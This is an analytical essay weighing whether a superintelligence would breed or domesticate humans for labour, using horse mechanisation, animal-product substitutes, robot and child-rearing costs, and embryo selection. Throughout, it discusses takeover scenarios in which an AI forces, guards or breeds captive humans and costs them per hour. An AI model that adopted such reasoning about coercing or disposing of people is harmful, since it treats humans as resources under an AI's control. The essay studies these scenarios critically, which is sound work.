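If the restated premise is true, people should stop breeding an animal for a function once they find something that performs it better. The American farm horse is probably the best-known test. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, a drop of nearly 90 per cent. The table combines their figures with those in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

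| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1958–60 | 3.3 million (1958) | 72% (1959) | 97% (1960) |

Horses in towns and mines were replaced sooner than farm horses. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, as motor vehicles took over haulage. The number of trucks on American farms also grew, from about 140,000 in 1920 to about 900,000 in 1930.

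Tractors took four decades to replace horses on farms, partly because early tractors could not do all of a horse's work. These huge machines could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

A farmer with a healthy team of horses had to compare the full price of a new tractor with the cost of feeding animals he already owned. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and feed, which probably made it cheaper to keep a team for a few more years. They treat the switch to tractors as a problem of replacing old equipment, and think tractors had a clearer advantage than earlier comparisons of running costs suggested.

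Small farms were the last to switch to machines. Csorba found that work animals were by then most common in the South Atlantic and East South Central states, where labour was cheap and many farmers grew only a few acres of cotton or tobacco. These farmers usually could not afford a tractor and its implements unless they could also hire themselves out to neighbours. Even so, they had little work left for their animals. In 1956 about a third of American farms used horses or mules, and about two thirds of those used them for fewer than ten days a year.

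Much of what tractors saved was the labour and land needed to keep draft animals. By Department of Agriculture estimates, tractors in 1944 saved about 940 million hours of fieldwork and another 760 million hours of feeding and caring for animals, compared with the years around 1920. The cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

People at the time found it hard to judge how fast tractors would replace horses. *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, a Missouri publication with figures up to 1927, reported that the number of tractors on American farms had grown from 246,000 to 800,000 in seven years. It still concluded that farms would not soon do without horses, because horses remained better for some kinds of work and some farms. That prediction held for quite a long time, as more than 70 per cent of farms still had horses or mules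 in 1940.

Farmers seem to have cut back on breeding horses before they cut back on using them. The total number of horses and mules peaked in 1918, but the number of working age (three years and over) kept rising until 1923, so the number of younger animals must have fallen in between. A foal born in 1918 would start work in 1921 and might work for well over a decade, so a farmer who expected to buy a tractor had good reason not to raise foals, even if he still needed his adult horses every day.

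Breeders could hardly have improved horses as fast as manufacturers improved tractors. Ford introduced the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, in 1917, and the Farmall followed seven years later, after about one horse generation. One manufacturer put rubber tyres on its new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. The tyres raised pulling efficiency by as much as half in some uses.

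### The argument from horses to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, use the horse as a warning. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the objection that some horses survived. They agree that a few stayed useful and that people kept others because they loved them. But the population fell by more than 80 per cent, and they say that a similar collapse among humans would be the worst event in history. (They put the peak around 1910, a few years before the peak in the farm figures, which makes little difference to the argument.)

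Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would have kept even fewer real horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. So humans could survive a superintelligence only by staying useful to it or by being something it cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not stay useful, because an AI would get more out of the same matter and energy by arranging it differently. They also think an AI built in a race is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

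The later history of horses supports their explanation of why horses survived. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. The number on farms alone was higher than in 1960. After nearly all the work had gone, horse numbers recovered because people liked horses.

The history of horses does not fully support the claim that humans could not stay useful. Horses stayed useful for decades to farmers who could not afford a tractor, and in jobs that tractors did badly. A superintelligence might overcome such obstacles far faster than American farmers did, but that depends on what it can build and at what cost, and the history of horses offers little evidence about either.

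As machines replaced horses, breeding fell and killing rose, but for humans one could happen without the other. Csorba compares the number of horses and mules that inspected plants slaughtered for animal food with the yearly fall in the farm population. The slaughter equalled 6 per cent of the fall in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. These figures leave out other slaughterhouses. The fall is also a net figure, so if farmers were still raising foals, more animals left the farm population than it shows, and the share that became food was lower. But at least part of the decline came from farmers not replacing animals that died. The fall in breeding is the part relevant to whether a superintelligence would breed humans for work, and it happened much as the restated premise predicts.

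### Insulin without pancreases

People replaced insulin from animals with insulin made by bacteria. From the early 1920s, people with diabetes injected insulin that drug companies extracted from the pancreases of slaughtered cattle and pigs. In 1978 scientists in California gave bacteria synthetic copies of the human insulin genes, and the bacteria made human insulin. The United States approved the resulting drug, which Eli Lilly sold as Humulin, in 1982. American production of beef insulin for people ended in 1998, and that of pork insulin ended around the beginning of 2006. The change took more than twenty years, even though the substitute matched the human hormone more closely than the animal versions did.

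The substitute worked partly because people need so little insulin. Someone who injects 40 units a day uses about half a gram a year, so a manufacturer can spend a lot per gram and still sell an affordable product. Replacing a food that people eat by the kilogram is much harder.

Insulin made by bacteria replaced insulin from pig pancreases, but farmers kept raising pigs because they raised them for meat and the pancreas was a by-product. The economic reason for keeping an animal disappears only when people have replaced everything valuable it supplies.

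### Meat and milk

Meat and milk have been much harder to replace. *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* puts the world's annual output of chicken meat at about 140 million tonnes and rising. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, is meant to supply the same food without the animal. The first cultivated beef burger cost around $300,000 in 2013. Costs have fallen greatly since, but companies rarely publish them, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates for large factories that do not exist yet.

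The engineer David Humbird estimated in 2021 that even a large, efficient plant would spend about 37 dollars to produce a kilogram of cells. Wholesale chicken in the United States costs a few dollars a kilogram. In 2024, Laura Pasitka and colleagues estimated about 14 dollars a kilogram for chicken grown in a continuous process, also in a hypothetical factory. Growing cells this way is expensive partly because the factory has to pay for things a live chicken does itself, such as digesting cheap feed, fighting off infections and keeping its cells at the right temperature. Cells in a tank need purified nutrients, and they need sterile conditions because bacteria grow much faster and can ruin a whole batch.

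Cultivated meat reached a few more buyers in 2025. American regulators cleared a cultivated salmon and a cultivated pork fat, Australia approved a cultivated quail, and a British shop sold dog treats containing cultivated chicken. By the end of the year, seven American states had passed permanent or temporary bans on its sale, and the Texas ban runs until September 2027. Believer Meats, which had built one of the world's largest cultivated meat plants in North Carolina, shut down in December. In 2026 cultivated meat is still a negligible part of what people eat, and it has had no visible effect on the number of farm animals.

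Precision fermentation uses engineered microbes to make particular animal proteins for food, the same method used to make insulin in bacteria. It has succeeded with chymosin, the enzyme that curdles milk for cheese, which manufacturers used to get from calves' stomachs. The United States approved a microbial version in 1990, and most American cheesemakers now use it. Like insulin, chymosin is valuable in tiny amounts.

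Milk proteins are a harder market. American shops have sold ice cream with microbial whey protein since about 2019, but ordinary whey is a cheap by-product of cheesemaking, so it is hard to undercut. In 2025 and 2026 microbial milk proteins were still specialised ingredients with no large share of the dairy market. Milk also contains fat, sugar, minerals and several other proteins, so a factory that makes one protein replaces only one of milk's ingredients.

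Whether a substitute replaces an animal product depends on buyers' preferences as well as cost. Some buyers want meat to come from an animal, even if they never see the animal and have no affection for it, so they would not regard a chemically identical product as the same thing. An AI that wanted only some physical output from humans would not have this reason to refuse a substitute.

### Dogs and cats

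Dogs used to herd, guard, hunt and pull loads, and cats killed the mice that ate stored grain. Fences, alarms, vehicles, traps and poison now do much of this work in rich countries. If people had kept dogs and cats only for work, their numbers should have fallen as farm horse numbers did.

The number of pet dogs in the United States, by contrast, grew from about 53 million in 1996 to about 90 million in 2024, and the number of pet cats from about 60 million to about 74 million, according to estimates by the American Veterinary Medical Association. Most of these animals had never done any farm work, so the species did not need that work to remain common. The figures cannot show exactly what happened when the work disappeared, because they start long after the main change. Pets also benefited from the decline of the horse, since most of the horse meat that American plants produced for animals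 in the 1950s went to dogs and cats.

Affection protects some types of dog better than others. British cooks once kept a small, long-bodied dog that ran inside a wheel to turn meat over the fire. After mechanical spits and new ovens made the job unnecessary, people stopped breeding these turnspit dogs, and the type disappeared in the nineteenth century. Owners who wanted company could choose a different dog, so a general fondness for dogs did not keep this type in existence.

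Outside rich countries, the number of dogs depends on more than work or affection. Many dogs live freely and feed on rubbish, so a machine that did a herding dog's job would have little effect on their numbers.

### When a substitute displaces an animal

These cases suggest that people replace an animal when they have no attachment to the animal itself and a substitute does everything they wanted from it at a lower total cost.

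| Animal and use | Same function? | Lower full cost? | Attachment to the animal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses for farm work | Mostly, once general-purpose tractors appeared | Yes, though later on small farms | Some | Farm numbers fell by nearly 90% |
| Horses for riding | No | Varies | Strong | Millions remain |
| Pigs and cattle for insulin | Yes | Eventually | None needed for this use | The use ended in the United States, but farmers kept the animals for meat |
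| Cattle and chickens for food | Only partly so far | No | Usually little, but many buyers want animal meat | Almost no displacement |
| Dogs and cats | For many kinds of work, but less so for company | Often, for the work | Strong | Numbers grew in the United States |

Whether a machine can replace an animal depends on everything the animal is used for. A farmer whose tractor could only plough still needed horses for other jobs, and since he had to feed them anyway, he saved less by ploughing with the tractor. Machines can therefore take over most of what an animal does and have little effect for years on how many are kept, until a further improvement removes the last job that justified keeping them.

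The full cost includes land, care, buildings and the price of changing over, as well as the work itself. It varies between buyers, which is why rich wheat farmers gave up their horses long before poor cotton farmers did. It also depends on whether an animal is already grown or still has to be raised.

People's attachment to an animal can keep its population going when the first two conditions hold, but it tends to change what they breed it for. Most American horses today are kept for riding or out of affection, so their owners have little reason to select them for pulling a plough. Whether an AI might keep humans as pets is a separate question from whether it would breed them as workers.

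The three conditions are only a rough guide because they come from a handful of cases in which humans made all the decisions. The distinction between using existing animals and breeding new ones may be the most useful part for thinking about human labour. A superintelligence might find people worth using while its own machines were still scarce or clumsy, just as farmers with a tractor on order went on using the horses they had. Breeding people for the work would make sense only if it expected to still lack a good substitute when the children grew up.

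## What a human worker costs beside a machine that does the same work

A superintelligence that bred technicians for its power station would have to support each child for about 18 years before getting any work in return. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend $233,610, before inflation, to raise a child born in 2015 through age 17. The estimate includes expenses such as housing, food and childcare, but not public schooling. American school systems spent about $15,600 per pupil in 2022, or about $203,000 over 13 years, which brings the total to about $436,000.

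The adult then needs food, shelter and medical care every day but works for only part of it. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year from 18 to 65 works 94,000 hours in total, about a sixth of their life to that point. The rest goes on childhood, sleep, illness and leisure.

Unwilling workers also need guards. American federal prisons, which supply food, shelter, medical care and guards, spent about $44,000 per inmate in 2023. Captive technicians might cost more to guard than prisoners, because they would need tools and access to the pumps, and one person with a spanner could do a lot of damage. Breeding for docility could eventually lower this cost, but not for the first generations.

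An AI would have no reason to copy American standards of living. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is three dollars per person per day. At that rate, 18 years of childhood cost about $19,700, and an adult costs about $1,100 a year. This is close to a minimum, and it leaves out the unpaid parental care that young children need to survive. It also buys very little teaching or medicine, so spending this little would be a poor way to produce technicians.

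### Software and robots

Each human worker has to be raised from childhood, but developers can pay once to train a model and then copy it to as many computers as they have. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged developers $10 for a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words. A person who wrote 1,000 words an hour would need 750 hours, which would cost about $5,400 at the American federal minimum wage. This comparison understates the software's cost, because the price also covers words the model generates while reasoning, and someone may have to check the result. But even if only one word in twenty were useful, 750,000 useful words would cost about $200.

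Physical work is much harder to automate. The industry shipped about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation from 2026. A Chinese official expects the country to build more than 100,000 in 2026, while City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives a forecast of 62,500 Chinese shipments. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* that most of the machines are for show so far.

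Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. The Kuavo, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese firm Leju Robotics, sold for about $46,000 on average in 2025, 26 per cent less than the year before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Unitree cut prices from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, though buyers do not consider its humanoids useful for much beyond entertainment and research. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (2026) reports that Unitree advertised a two-armed robot without walking legs from $4,290 in August 2026. The NEO, a household robot from 1X, costs $20,000, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs human help with chores (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

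A cheap robot can still be expensive labour if it is slow. A manager at the robot maker UBTech said that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. According to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), a person had to change the robot's hand for a different task because the robot could not do it itself. A staff member at a training centre that UBTech equipped in southern China told Reuters that the robots did simple tasks at 20 per cent of human speed or output.

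The best factory results come from narrow jobs. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, a Kuavo robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. City News Service reports that about a dozen of the robots loaded over 60,000 parts in a year, with about 1,000 hours of running time and a success rate above 98 per cent. At 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take less than 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. That would mean each robot ran for about 80 hours and was idle for most of the year.

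A humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months. Its only task was loading metal parts, and it loaded 90,000 of them, about one every 50 seconds. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoids in car factories, such robots slow down or stop when a part is different or in an unexpected position. The report also cites a study by the firm Nexery, which puts the cost of a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $105,000 to $235,000), far above the advertised prices of many robots.

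The table converts these figures into a cost per hour of work at human speed, assuming that a robot lasts five years and works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year. The costs exclude electricity, repairs and supervision for the robots, and pensions for the humans.

| Worker | Main assumptions | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human, American costs | $436,000 to raise and teach, then $44,000 a year in custody | $27 |
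| Human, bare survival | $3 a day for life, with no teaching or guards | $0.76 |
| Kuavo robot | $46,000, 40% of human speed | $4.80 |
| Complete factory system | $170,000, 40% of human speed | $18 |
| Better robot, hypothetical | $20,000, 80% of human speed | $1.04 |

If the Kuavo worked only 1,250 hours a year, like the robot at BMW, its cost would rise to about $18 an hour. So humans at bare survival are cheaper than any robot in the table, at least for physical work that people can do hungry and untaught, and the humans can also do things that the robots can't.

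An AI could also use machines other than humanoids. A fixed robotic arm can finish a cycle in about ten seconds, faster than the skilled worker, and the carmaker Xiaomi says machines do 91 per cent of the assembly at its Beijing plant. Manufacturers want humanoids largely because the aisles, shelves and handles in their older factories suit human bodies. A superintelligence designing a new power station could put every pump where a simple arm could reach it, and would then need far fewer technicians, human or humanoid.

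### Teaching one robot or a thousand children

Robots still learn slowly. An experienced trainer at the Chinese centre might need 50 attempts to get one usable movement, and a novice might need 300. Models that turn vision into action also adapt poorly, so a robot trained on a task at one workstation may fail when the lighting or the angle changes. An analyst told Reuters that the industry had about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data and needed 100 million.

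A child is awake for about 90,000 hours before turning 18, so 100 million hours is roughly the waking childhoods of 1,100 people. But the robots' data would only have to be collected once, because every later robot could start with a copy of what the others had learned, whereas every new child would have to learn even basic skills such as holding a spanner.

The time needed to collect the data depends on the number of robots and how much of what they record is usable. If 100,000 robots each recorded eight usable hours a day, they would reach 100 million hours in about four months. If only one in 50 of those hours was usable, they would need about 17 years, almost as long as it takes to raise a child. Ten times as many robots would cut this to less than two years. Even 100 million hours may not be enough, since the estimate is a guess about methods that are changing quickly.

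### Food, heat and thought

In the film *The Matrix*, machines farm humans for electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls this highly unlikely and adds, without a source, that a human body generates only as much electricity as a potato. A short calculation is more convincing than that comparison.

A human body uses about 100 watts on average over a quiet day, which adds up to 8.64 million joules, or about 2,065 kilocalories of food. Nearly all of that energy leaves the body as heat. Because the body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings, even a perfect engine working between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn only about 5.5 per cent of that heat into useful work. A captive who eats enough to supply 100 watts would therefore yield at most about 5.5 watts.

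Pedalling is better but still wasteful. A fit person can keep up about 75 watts for eight hours, which produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours. Muscles turn at most about a quarter of the extra food energy into motion, so the pedaller has to eat roughly twice as much as on a quiet day. A power station that burned all of that day's food at 40 per cent efficiency would generate more than three times as much energy. Growing the food wastes far more. Crops rarely store even 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them as food, while a solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity. Covering the field with panels would therefore yield at least 160 times as much energy as feeding pedallers from it, even without counting the food they ate as children.

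Humans compare much better with machines at thinking. A brain runs on about 20 watts. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that it does the equivalent of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's B200 chip does about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second at the precision often used to train AI, and draws up to 1,000 watts. Matching a brain would therefore take 5 to 500 of these chips and 5 to 500 kilowatts. On these figures, the chips would use 250 to 25,000 times as much power as the brain.

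An AI short of electricity might therefore value human brains for whatever they do well. But operations per second are a poor measure of useful work. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a resting person uses in about nine seconds. A person who takes ten minutes to write a similar answer uses about 70 times as much energy. The gap narrows or reverses for long jobs that take a model thousands of steps, and for jobs that current models do badly.

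The brain's advantage would also have to last until the children grew up. If the work chips do per joule doubled every two and a half years, close to the trend of recent decades, it would increase about 150-fold in 18 years. That would nearly close the smaller gap and cut the larger one to about 170-fold. So if the higher estimate of the brain's capacity is right, and AI software cannot do the same thinking with fewer operations, human brains could stay competitive for a long time.

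### Waiting eighteen years

Work that arrives in 18 years is worth less than the same work today, because the resources could have produced something else in the meantime. Economists express this with a discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, work worth 100 dollars in 18 years is worth 100 ÷ 1.05<sup>18</sup>, or about 42 dollars, now. The money spent raising the child also has an opportunity cost, since it could have earned the same rate elsewhere.

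| Return available elsewhere | Present value of $100 of work in 18 years | What $1,000 a year for 18 years would have grown to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42 | $28,000 |
| 10% | $18 | $46,000 |
| 30% | $0.89 | $372,000 |

Even a perfectly patient superintelligence might face these figures, because the rate that matters is how fast it could multiply its resources by other means, such as factories that make parts for more factories. Thirty per cent is high for a human business but might be low for an AI with good robots. Nexery expects humanoid systems to cost about 1.3 million crowns (around $62,000) by the end of the decade and then to pay for themselves in under a year at labour-intensive sites. This forecast depends on parts getting cheaper. If it is even roughly right, a machine bought at that price would repay it many times over before a child born at the same time could start work.

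The delay would matter little if the AI had no better use for its resources. An AI at the physical limits of growth, with all its land and energy already in use, might get returns near zero on further investment. It would then compare the resources needed to maintain a human and a machine indefinitely, and by then it would presumably have very good machines.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

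Economists have a well-known reason to think people could keep working alongside machines that were better at everything. Two parties can gain from trade if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce, which economists call its comparative advantage. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either one, while an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video.

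Suppose an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video, while a person uses 10,000 joules to make either. With the energy needed for one video, the AI could make four hamburgers, but the person could make only one. Both therefore gain if the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

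The principle leaves out what the AI could do with the person's energy. In the example, the person used 10,000 joules and saved the AI 10, but the AI could make 500 videos with 10,000 joules. Trade makes sense here because the person already exists and already has the energy. An AI deciding where the next 10,000 joules should go would do far better to use them itself than to give them to another human, whether that human already exists or would have to be created.

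The person's pay may not cover their upkeep either. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. He thinks that once machines can do all human work, land and energy will be the main constraints in the long run, and demand from machines will raise the price of farmland. The lowest price of labour would then depend on the cost of keeping a machine running. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends or welfare.

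Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model, AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. A worker is then worth the computing power it would take to do their job, so wages never fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before. The two economists differ mainly because Barnett holds land and energy fixed in the long run, whereas Restrepo lets computing resources (and the energy to run them, where necessary) grow without limit. Restrepo's result gives less reason to breed humans than it seems to, because he takes the number of people as given and leaves out the cost of feeding and raising them.

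Restrepo also explains why an AI would not leave a vital job to people permanently. Suppose machines build and run power stations while people repair the pumps. The number of working stations would soon depend on how many people could repair pumps. The AI could breed more people, but if every woman had four children, the population would only double in a generation. The investment bank BofA expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to grow 60-fold between 2025 and 2030. Restrepo concludes that as computing power grows, machines will eventually do every job on which economic growth depends, and that only less essential work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, might be left to people.

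Gains from trade also require that each side can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and makes its people produce wine or cloth. The dictator still has a reason to give each person the work they are relatively best at, but the workers need not gain anything. Horses could not refuse to trade with their owners, so comparative advantage never protected them, and it would not protect people an AI could force to work.

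Other writers have more faith in trade. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialise, which should keep them from being replaced as horses were. It concedes that this is not a mathematical deduction. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new tasks for humans seem to have appeared faster so far than machines have replaced old ones. That is reasonable evidence about past machines, but those machines could not also do the new tasks.

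### Could people stay useful?

Gregory Stock makes the most concrete argument for human usefulness in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book. He imagines an ambitious AI that considers making humans its servants. It would want them to build power stations and chip factories and to mine rare earths, a job it thinks too messy for robots. Stock points out that people already do all of this cheaply, and he sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of such willing workers.

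The Effective Altruism Forum essay that compared humans to bees also suggests that an AI that wanted rare orchids could search for them itself and pay people to pick them, instead of building thousands of robots to look for them. People could also train robots, or teach an AI about emotion and taste. The essay draws on Grace (2023). *We don't trade with ants* disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer us, and argues that they could do useful jobs in spaces too small for people if we could tell them what we wanted. An AI could talk to humans, so it wouldn't face that obstacle to trade.

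Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that humans are useful for many things, but they think humans are hardly ever the best option. In chess, a human and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use an AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed far more than human minds do and used less energy.

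Their chess example is good evidence about thinking in a narrow domain but weak evidence about mining or picking orchids. It also concerns what a superintelligence would do once it had time to build alternatives, while Stock's strongest examples come from the period before then. Both views can be right at different times. In Stock's own story of how an AI might eventually dispose of humanity, people spend a century helping it build robots that can do everything humans do.

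People at the Chinese centre train robots by wearing headsets and guiding them through sorting crates and packing noodles. They supply something the machines lack, but this work is an especially temporary kind of usefulness because each hour they record slightly reduces the need for human help.

None of these examples involves breeding workers. The miners and engineers in Stock's account work for wages or because they find the work exciting. The orchid pickers would be people who were already alive, and if we could talk to ants, we would probably start by hiring ants that already existed.

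### How long would an AI depend on people?

A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow would still need people to repair its power lines, run its chip factories and deliver its spare parts. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a shortage of computing equipment and robots could limit the output of AI that can broadly replace human thinking. The severity of that limit depends partly on how much of the existing equipment, designed for human hands, the AI could also operate.

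Forecasts of when robots will be good enough vary a lot:

- UBTech hopes its Walker will reach 80 per cent of human performance by 2027. One analyst called its targets "very ambitious" and another thought its goals feasible.
- The staff member at the training centre thought the robots there might catch up with people in two or three years.
- City News Service reports that wiring, welding, painting and polishing cars are at least eight years away for humanoids.
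- In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace led, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better than humans. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

Companies that sell robots have a reason to be optimistic. The two survey questions are nearly the same, but their answers differ by 69 years, so neither date deserves much confidence. AI has also improved quickly since the researchers answered. Still, with dates ranging from 2027 to 2116, the wait could be much shorter or much longer than the average human generation of about 27 years.

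A superintelligence would depend on people from the time it appeared until it had adequate machines, and these dates don't measure that interval. If good robots came first, there would be almost no such period. If the superintelligence came first, it would by definition be far better at engineering than the forecasters had in mind, and it would have a strong reason to work on robots, so its robots would probably arrive sooner than the forecasts imply. However, mines and factories take years to build even with perfect plans, and some experiments cannot be hurried.

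A large robot workforce could be built in less than a generation. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, most of them far heavier than a humanoid robot. A robot industry of that size would produce about 1.6 billion robots in 18 years, nearly half the number of people who now work worldwide, and the robots could work longer hours. Building up to that scale would take time, but children conceived on the day the superintelligence appeared would not start work for nearly 19 years. It seems more likely than not that a superintelligence free to build what it wanted would have adequate machines by then, but this judgement could easily be wrong because nobody has seen such a system.

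If the period of dependence is shorter than that, breeding would not supply any workers in time. The AI would have to pay, persuade or force people who are already alive. Paying and persuading look cheaper than force in most cases, because willing technicians need fewer guards and are less likely to break the pumps. State Grid, a Chinese power company, plans to spend $1 billion on robots for work such as grid maintenance, and state media say each robot would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. An AI that could earn money could pay human technicians that much while it waited for machines.

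Even if the AI depended on humans for much longer, breeding them would not be the obvious choice. People have children without an AI's help, so the supply of ordinary workers would continue. The AI would need a breeding programme only if ordinary people were not good enough, and it could first try hiring better ones. If it hired the steadiest tenth of the population, its technicians would immediately be about 1.75 standard deviations steadier than average. If it bred from that tenth instead, and steadiness had a heritability of 0.4, their children would be only 0.7 standard deviations steadier than average. Breeding would therefore take about three generations to match hiring.

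About one person in 740 also already meets the more ambitious target of 3 standard deviations above average, which strict breeding would take about 135 years to reach. In a world of eight billion people, that is some 11 million, including children, which is more than enough to staff many power stations. Finding them would mean testing a lot of people, but tests are much cheaper than five generations of controlled reproduction.

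Breeding human workers would be worthwhile only if several unusual things were true together. Robotics would have to stall for many decades, perhaps because fine control of robotic hands turned out to be much harder than writing software, or because war or shortages kept the AI from building chips and motors. The AI would also have to need more exceptional workers than it could find among the living, or traits more extreme than any living person has. And it would have to foresee all this well in advance, since a stall it noticed only after 30 years could not have been its reason to start breeding 30 years earlier. If a disaster left only a few thousand people alive, an AI without robots would have a reason to raise more children, though it would need more people before it needed more skilled ones. An AI might also want to keep humans in case its machines failed, but they would not have to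 be good at any particular job.

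## Whether genetic tools make domesticating humans worthwhile

The estimate that it would take 135 years to make people 3 standard deviations steadier assumes that each generation has to grow up before it can produce the next. *Are we the Wolves now?* rejects this assumption by pointing to three technologies: CRISPR, which cuts and rewrites DNA at a chosen place; in vitro gametogenesis, which grows eggs and sperm from other cells; and artificial wombs. If these tools work, breeding slowly does little to protect humans.

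The essay doesn't estimate how much time any of the tools would save. They work in different ways, and artificial wombs would save almost no time.

### What DNA tests did for dairy cattle

Dairy farmers have already sped up breeding with a method called genomic selection. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters, and had to wait for them to grow up and calve. A DNA test now replaces most of this wait. Breeders measure many animals to find which of many thousands of DNA markers tend to accompany high yields. They can then score a newborn calf from its markers alone.

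Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the first official genomic scores came out in January 2009. Breeders rank bulls by net merit, a dollar estimate of the lifetime profit their genes will bring. The average net merit of Holstein bulls entering service rose by $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and by $85 a year after 2011. Wiggans and Carrillo attribute the doubling mainly to the generation interval being cut in half.

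*Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response*, a paper on breeding pulse crops, gives the ages behind this change. Bulls' fathers used to be about 7 years old when their sons were born, and are now under 2.5. The mothers' age fell from about 4 to nearly 2.5. According to *generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in Hoard's Dairyman, the time between the birth of a Holstein bull and the birth of his daughter's son fell from 10.5 years to 4.

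Shorter generations did not always speed up progress proportionally. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) studied three French breeds whose generation intervals fell by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2. Yearly gains rose by 50, 71 and 33 per cent, so progress per generation fell by about a tenth in the first two breeds and a third in the last. A likely reason is that a calf's DNA score is less accurate than the milk records of many daughters. American progress was also speeding up before the tests arrived, from a yearly gain of only $13 in 2000 to 2004.

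With a DNA test, an AI could choose human parents at 15 without waiting to see how they work at 30 or guessing it from their behaviour. This makes the earlier figure of 75 years, for five generations of 15 years each, more realistic. The test can't reduce the figure further, because it can't make a child fertile. Dairy breeders have reached the same limit. Wiggans and Carrillo describe the ages of bulls' parents as "near the biological minimum".

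Some breeders are trying to get below that minimum. *In Vitro Production of Embryos from Prepubertal Holstein Cattle* describes how they could take eggs from a two-month-old buffalo calf, fertilise them in a laboratory and implant the embryos in adult females. The calf would become a genetic mother at about one year old, up to two years sooner than usual.

DNA scores also become less accurate over time. Chromosomes reshuffle in every generation, which gradually separates the markers from the genes that affect the trait, so breeders have to keep measuring new animals. The American dairy programme held 6.6 million DNA profiles by August 2022. An AI that wanted to breed people with steadier hands would first have to test the hand steadiness and DNA of very many adults, though it could use people already alive.

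### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can test a few cells from each before choosing one to implant. Embryo selection means choosing the embryo with the best polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Most of the research is about intelligence. A superintelligence might not care much about its human workers' intelligence, but the same mathematics applies to other traits.

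The best-known estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. This figure follows if the DNA variants that a score can capture account for half of the variance in IQ, and the variance among siblings is half of that (15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, reports that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points more than one chosen at random.

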